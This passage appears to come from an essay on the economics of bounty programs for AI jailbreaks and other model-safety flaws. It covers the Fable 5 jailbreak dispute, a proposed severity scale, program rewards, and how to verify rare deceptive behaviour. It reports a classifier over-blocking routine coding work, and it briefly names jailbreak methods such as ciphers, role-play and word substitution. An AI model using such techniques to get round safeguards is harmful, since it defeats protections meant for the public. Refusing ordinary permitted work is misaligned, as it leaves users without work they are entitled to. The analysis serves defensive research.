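2. Defenders need exactly this kind of help every day.
3. A model that can repair a flaw has to be able to recognize it, so a developer can't remove one ability and keep the other.
4. The behavior therefore cannot meaningfully be fixed, and trying to fix it would weaken the model for defenders.

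Others held that the safeguards had failed. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had bypassed the restriction. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks called the finding a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate the public model from the unrestricted one. A source close to the government told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

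Thezvi, who thinks nothing went wrong, states the critics' case more carefully. If a bear escapes from its cage and eats only two flowers, the keepers still have a problem. Fable 5 first refused to help and then did much the same work. That work was harmless, but the next request might not be.

The dispute therefore depends on whether the technique could have unlocked abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Thezvi proposes testing this on real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that weaker models could not. People who don't know where the flaw is would try to exploit the software, one group using Fable 5 with the reported technique and another using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If the first group does no better, the technique gives attackers no advantage over using those other models.

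Anthropic's comparison is weaker evidence than this experiment would be. It shows that less capable models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show what else Fable 5 might have done. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Still, the critics are right that a harmless demonstration cannot settle the question.

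The fix partly confirmed Moussouris' prediction. Anthropic blocked the technique, but it admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 then passes those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moussouris objects in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this slows defenders while attackers keep using open-weight and foreign models. Neither side has measured how much useful work the classifier blocks.

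### A scale for severity

During the dispute, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

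Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. The last column of the table follows from the value formulas above and is not part of the scale.

| Axis | A jailbreak scores high if | Effect on its price |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | it takes users far beyond existing tools and speeds up even experts | raises it |
| Breadth | the same technique works for many targets and types of attack | raises it |
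| Ease of weaponization | turning it into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | raises it |
| Discoverability | the technique is public or easy to find | lowers it |

As a jailbreak becomes easier to discover, it becomes more dangerous but less valuable to sell. Someone might buy a technique that only one person knows, even though it scores zero for discoverability. Once the technique is on a public website, it gets the maximum score because anyone can misuse it, but nobody will pay for it.

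Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same finding today would score zero on capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

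Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique produced one exceptionally dangerous flaw, if the developer could not quickly block the technique, or if the technique became worse when combined with another jailbreak.

The drawback of adding the scores is that a jailbreak with a slight capability gain can still score high on the scale if it is broad, easy and public. In the value formula, a small capability gain keeps the total small however often someone uses the jailbreak.

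The choice of baseline could cause a bigger problem. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and the same jailbreak works on both. If reviewers compare each jailbroken model with the other, the jailbreak adds nothing in either case and scores zero for both. Neither company then has an urgent reason to act, although misusers would lose the capability if both companies fixed the flaw. Reviewers can avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model only with other models that haven't been jailbroken.

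Anthropic's test results would put Amazon's finding at CJS-0 on this scale. That rating supports Anthropic's position in a dispute about its own product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but warn that developers who grade jailbreaks themselves have a reason to understate severity, so they want independent experts to hear appeals.

### Flaws that nobody else wants to buy

A jailbreak is one kind of model-safety flaw, a fault in a model's behavior or safeguards rather than in the software that runs it. Other kinds have no obvious black-market value. For example, a criminal who learns that a model has a hidden tendency to deceive its users gains very little, because they can't direct the deception at anyone. An exception would be a model that deceives people only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, since anyone who knew the phrase could use it.

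A bounty program has no rival buyers for such a flaw, but the flaw may still be expensive to find. If, for example, a search for hidden deception cost $5,000 and succeeded one time in ten, finders would need about $50,000 per success to break even, less whatever the reputation is worth to them.

The purpose of the bounty also changes, because there are no attackers to beat to the flaw. The main danger is that too few people search for it, since no attack will ever draw attention to it and the model may go on misleading users until somebody looks.

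Secrecy matters less too, because publishing the flaw gives attackers little to use. A finder who gets no reward can publish it to build a reputation. The developer may then be the only party willing to pay for silence, but it may prefer not to know about the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

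## Bounty programs for jailbreaks and other model-safety flaws

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic came closest, because it already rewarded invited researchers for such reports. That month, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced that the company would pay invited testers who found universal jailbreaks in safeguards it had not yet released.

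Anthropic (2025) repeated the offer in May with newer classifiers and a higher reward, this time only for jailbreaks that draw out information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills. It promised to monitor the reports around the clock but did not mention a reward.

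OpenAI has concentrated on biology. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions and offered the main prize to the first person whose single prompt got GPT-5 to answer all of them. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions and covered the model only inside the Codex desktop app. OpenAI (2026) made the program ongoing in July 2026 and doubled the prize. A universal biology jailbreak still earns less than a third of the $172,000 that Pogorelec reports for the best software findings.

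In March 2026, OpenAI also launched a Safety Bug Bounty that anyone can enter (OpenAI, 2026). It covers the hijacking of agents and similar abuse, and *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists a top award of $7,500.

Two programs cover several companies' models. 0DIN, which belongs to the browser maker Mozilla, buys flaws in models from more than a dozen developers (rules in 0DIN, 2026; prices in 0DIN, *Program Scope*). Gray Swan runs contests. In its largest so far, participants attack agents with prompt injection, and Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsor the prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

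| Program | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | universal jailbreaks on weapons or hacking | $15,000 | invited testers |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | universal jailbreaks on weapons | $25,000 | invited testers |
| Anthropic on HackerOne, mid-2026 | hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | none announced | security researchers |
| OpenAI biology bounty, since September 2025 | universal jailbreaks on biology | $25,000, then $50,000 | vetted applicants who sign a secrecy agreement |
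| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, since March 2026 | hijacked agents and other abuse | $7,500 | the public |
| 0DIN | flaws in many developers' models | $15,000, but $500–$1,000 for a typical jailbreak | the public |
| Gray Swan contest, October 2026 | prompt injection against agents | $300,000 in total | the public |

### Why most jailbreaks earn nothing

Google and Microsoft pay for flaws in their AI products but not for jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues (cases where a model behaves differently than its developer intended). Google says a bounty program is the wrong format for content problems and asks users to report them inside the product. Its top award is for attacks that change a victim's account or data. Such an attack can begin with a prompt injection, in which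 case Google in effect pays for the damage the injection causes.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $250 to $30,000 and makes a similar distinction. It normally pays nothing for harmful content or for a prompt injection that affects only the person who typed it.

This pattern makes economic sense if the finder's alternative is to publish the flaw. Ignoring the cost of checking, the most a developer should pay for a private report is:

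> harm if the finder publishes first − harm if the finder reports privately

For a jailbreak with no capability gain, both amounts are close to zero. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* once explicitly excluded any harm that was already possible with other tools. But a single answer from a universal biology jailbreak might be enough to cause a disaster, so even a day of publicity could be very harmful. That may be why the largest individual prizes for jailbreaks are in biology.

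### What the tests found

In 2024, Anthropic asked testers to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and nobody succeeded. But Anthropic could not have sold the prototype they attacked as a product, because it refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run.

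In February 2025, the company opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four got answers to all eight. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water".

Anthropic judged that only one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the participant had fed the model parts of an answer and changed the prompt considerably for some questions. Anthropic had promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, but it paid all four, for a total of $55,000.

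That comes to about $15 per hour of testing, compared with the $100 to $250 per hour used earlier for expert time. Anthropic paid no prize to 335 of the participants.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives a total of thousands of hours, including work by governments and other outside groups. The company still thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

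### What does it mean to find nothing?

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After 1,000 hours without a find, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore:

> 3 ÷ 1,000 hours = one find per 333 hours

With a prize of $25,000 per find, a tester could expect to earn at most $75 an hour (0.003 finds an hour × $25,000), and possibly far less. The table applies the same method to all three tests, using the matching upper limit for a single find in the public challenge.

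| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks found | Upper limit per 1,000 hours | Most a tester could expect per hour at $25,000 per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 bounty | 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 | $25 |
| Anthropic's public challenge | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 | $32 |
| Fable 5 before release | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 | $75 |

These limits apply to the average hour, but some testers are much better than others. In a hypothetical example, experts work 50 of the 1,000 hours, and people who would never succeed work the other 950. The same result then gives a looser upper limit for the experts of three finds per 50 hours, or $1,500 an hour. An expert who needed 100 hours per find on average would have a 61% chance of finding nothing in those 50 hours. AISI's experts took about seven hours to break one leading model's biology safeguards, which suggests how far the best testers can be from the average.

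The public challenge also casts doubt on the assumption of a constant rate. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and then four people did in the last two. If success had been equally likely at any time, the chance of all four successes coming in the last two days would have been 0.7%. Perhaps people needed several days of practice. Anthropic also announced the prizes only on the third day, which may have attracted better testers. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody passed all eight levels.

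Other features of the challenge made it easier than real misuse. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone misusing the model would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could update them after an attack.

Even a very low discovery rate can produce many jailbreaks after release, because far more people try. Gray Swan's community has about 15,000 members. If each spent ten hours on a model, and they found one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours, they would find about 15 in total. That rate is one-thirtieth of the limit for Fable 5.

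### Competing with fame

There is little sign of a black market for jailbreaks, so a bounty program competes mainly with finders' option to publish for free. Many finders publish for fun, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Publishing also brings immediate recognition and doesn't require anyone's approval.

Suppose a finder has a 50% chance that the developer accepts a jailbreak as new and universal. With a $25,000 prize, reporting it is worth $12,500 on average. If the publicity from posting it would bring in $15,000 of future work, the finder does better by publishing. The developer could raise the prize above $30,000, or keep it at $25,000 and let finders describe accepted jailbreaks after a fix. If that delayed publicity were worth $8,000, reporting would be worth $16,500. Clearer rules would help too, because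 raising the chance of acceptance to 70% would make the original prize alone worth $17,500.

OpenAI's secrecy agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a successful tester gives up most of the publicity. 0DIN instead names finders who want credit, and publishes a jailbreak once it no longer affects mainstream models in any important way.

Developers can learn from published jailbreaks for free. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people notice on social media and public forums. Public posts make private reports worth less to the company, but people who want to misuse its models can read the same posts.

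### How the rules shape the search

In the race model, only the first finder of a flaw gains anything. A second report of the same software flaw adds little, but a second universal jailbreak may use a completely different weakness. OpenAI offered its full prize only to the first winner, so a tester with another technique had much less reason to keep working after someone else had won.

A single prize also means low expected pay when many testers compete for it. If 100 equally good testers spend 20 hours each and one of them is certain to win $50,000, each can expect $25 an hour. Automated search should make this worse, because tools that combine the same public techniques will find the same jailbreaks at about the same time, and the winner may be only a few minutes ahead.

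0DIN reduces that risk by splitting the reward among people who report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days. But for a low-severity flaw, it pays the full amount to the first finder, half to the second and a fifth to the third. Three friends who separately submit the same low-severity jailbreak could collect 170% of the normal reward. 0DIN checks identity documents before it pays, which makes it harder for one person to pose as three, but three people can still cooperate.

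Limiting a program to invited testers gives each of them a better chance of winning, but in the race model attackers also win more often. Anthropic says it limits participation so that it can give testers prompt feedback, which is harder when thousands of people take part. Vetting testers also makes a program less likely to give dangerous answers to someone who wants to use them.

Experience on paper is a poor guide to who will be good at finding flaws in models. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. According to Kahn, fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because testing agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan therefore offers beginners' challenges and invites the best participants to join professional tests. Automated tools may bring newcomers back, which would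 make work history even less useful for choosing testers.

Anthropic's proposed severity scale gives a jailbreak the lowest score for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That score is reasonable only while nobody else is likely to find the jailbreak. As automated search speeds up rediscovery, developers should treat a confidential jailbreak as one that will soon be public.

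A fixed list of questions makes results easy to check. In Anthropic's challenge, a model graded each answer by comparing it with one from a version without safeguards. The grader refused to judge about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic later calculated that fixing the grader's faults would have changed only 0.26% of all results.

If a technique has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it has an 11% chance of working on all ten questions in a set and a 33% chance of working on all five in a smaller set. OpenAI's change from ten questions to five may therefore have roughly tripled the chance of winning its prize on each attempt, if the questions were equally hard.

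An automated search can keep adjusting a prompt until it works on every listed question and almost nothing else. Such prompts would lead to more disputes like those after Anthropic's challenge, where three of the four participants who passed every level had not clearly found a universal jailbreak. A developer could hold back a second set of questions and pay the full prize only if the same technique also works on most of them.

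Small rewards for narrow jailbreaks are the most exposed to automation. If a search costs $20 per jailbreak and 0DIN pays $500, a finder has a strong incentive to submit hundreds. 0DIN recommends that finders send a short summary first, and replies within three business days on whether the flaw qualifies. It has also narrowed what it buys. Its price list still shows $100 for getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, but marks this "N/A" for every model listed. For many models, it no longer accepts jailbreaks about illegal drugs.

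**Testing before release.** Researchers who test a model before release can look for flaws while attackers have no access to it. Automated search like AISI's strengthens this advantage, because developers can run it themselves on an unreleased model without the risk of being banned.

If such a search cost a developer $5,000 per universal jailbreak, the developer would have no reason to pay outsiders $50,000 for the same jailbreaks. It would need outsiders only for the jailbreaks its own search missed, which would take longer to find. If each took 1,000 hours, the prize would have to be $100,000 to pay testers $100 an hour. Automation should therefore lead developers to offer fewer but larger prizes, much as Google has done for flaws in its phones.

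### Complaints about who gets paid

The Effective Altruism Forum essay criticizes OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty because outsiders cannot tell why the company accepts or rejects a report. When the essay appeared, the program had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the program's minimum. According to the essay, the most likely explanation for so few rewards and such low payments is that OpenAI's products are robust, but too few people may know about the program, or OpenAI may be keeping its costs down.

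The essay recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, and making it easier to join the private programs. These include Anthropic's current biology bounty, which according to the essay pays up to $35,000 and requires a secrecy agreement.

Developers have a good reason to withhold working prompts, especially in biology, but they could publish the number of reports they received, the share they accepted and the usual reasons for rejection without helping anyone misuse their models. Anthropic did much of this after its public challenge, when it explained why it did not count some of the jailbreaks as universal.

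### Legal protection and shared reports

A researcher testing for jailbreaks looks much like someone trying to misuse a model. Anthropic has suggested monitoring for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers and investigating them, which would catch most independent testers. Losing an account can easily outweigh a small reward. If a researcher has a 50% chance of earning $1,000 for a report and a 5% chance of losing an account worth $20,000 to their business, they would lose $500 on average.

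A safe harbor, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules, removes part of this risk. Anthropic makes this promise in its software bounty policy on HackerOne, but the company alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. The policy also excludes jailbreaks from the bounty program and gives an email address for reporting them, so it is unclear how far the promise protects people who look for jailbreaks. A stronger promise would cover jailbreak research explicitly, protect testers' accounts and let someone outside the company settle disputes.

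Sharing reports is harder when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. Anthropic says in its software policy that it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organizations. OpenAI's secrecy agreement for its biology bounty appears much stricter, and a tester who signs it may be unable to warn another developer about the same prompt.

0DIN offers one way around this because it deals with many developers. After it agrees on terms with the finder, it sends the affected company an overview, and the company can ask for the full report. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. But each extra recipient increases the chance of a leak. If ten organizations each have a 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is almost 10%.

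Shared reporting would also help fund larger rewards. If a jailbreak affects four companies and a private report is worth $40,000 to each, no company should pay more than $40,000 alone, while together they could pay $160,000. But each company would prefer to let the others pay. Gray Swan's contest avoids this problem by collecting the sponsors' money before anyone finds a flaw.

### Paying for flaws that appear only sometimes

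Some model-safety flaws are statistical. A model might deceive users in only 1% of runs, so a single transcript shows very little. None of the programs described here clearly pays for reports of such flaws. Google excludes alignment issues, and OpenAI considers flaws outside its listed categories only if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which a tendency to deceive may lack.

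OpenAI's bounty program requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. An Effective Altruism Forum essay objects that a flaw can do great damage even if it works only once. According to the essay, OpenAI accepts less reliable flaws if their impact is high, but the researcher has to prove that the result was not a fluke.

A better measure would count how often the flaw causes harm in practice:

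> extra incidents per month = (rate with the flaw − normal rate) × number of times the situation arises

A flaw that appears in 60% of runs, in a situation that arises 100 times a month, causes at most 60 incidents a month. If a model deceives users in 1% of conversations on some topic instead of the normal 0.1%, and there are a million such conversations a month, that is 9,000 extra incidents a month. Only the first flaw would qualify under a rule that requires a flaw to appear in at least 50% of runs.

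The developer could check a claim by running the model again under the conditions the finder describes. For example, it could run the model 1,000 times and pay if at least five runs are deceptive. The finder would then be paid about 97% of the time if the model's true rate of deception is 1%, but only 0.4% of the time if it is a normal 0.1%.

The runs have to be new, because a finder who tries thousands of prompts will always have some that looked bad by chance. Even with new runs, about four in 1,000 worthless claims would earn a payment. If each run cost $0.50, an invented figure, each check would cost $500. The developer could ask finders for a $500 deposit and refund it if the claim holds up, which would make it unprofitable to submit worthless claims in bulk.

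Someone also has to decide which runs are deceptive. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, 1,000 runs would produce about ten false alarms and about ten real cases, and a person would have to read all 20. At 15 minutes each, that would take five hours and cost $500 to $1,250. The total cost of checking a claim would then be $1,000 to $1,750, compared with the $50,000 it cost to find such a flaw in the earlier example.
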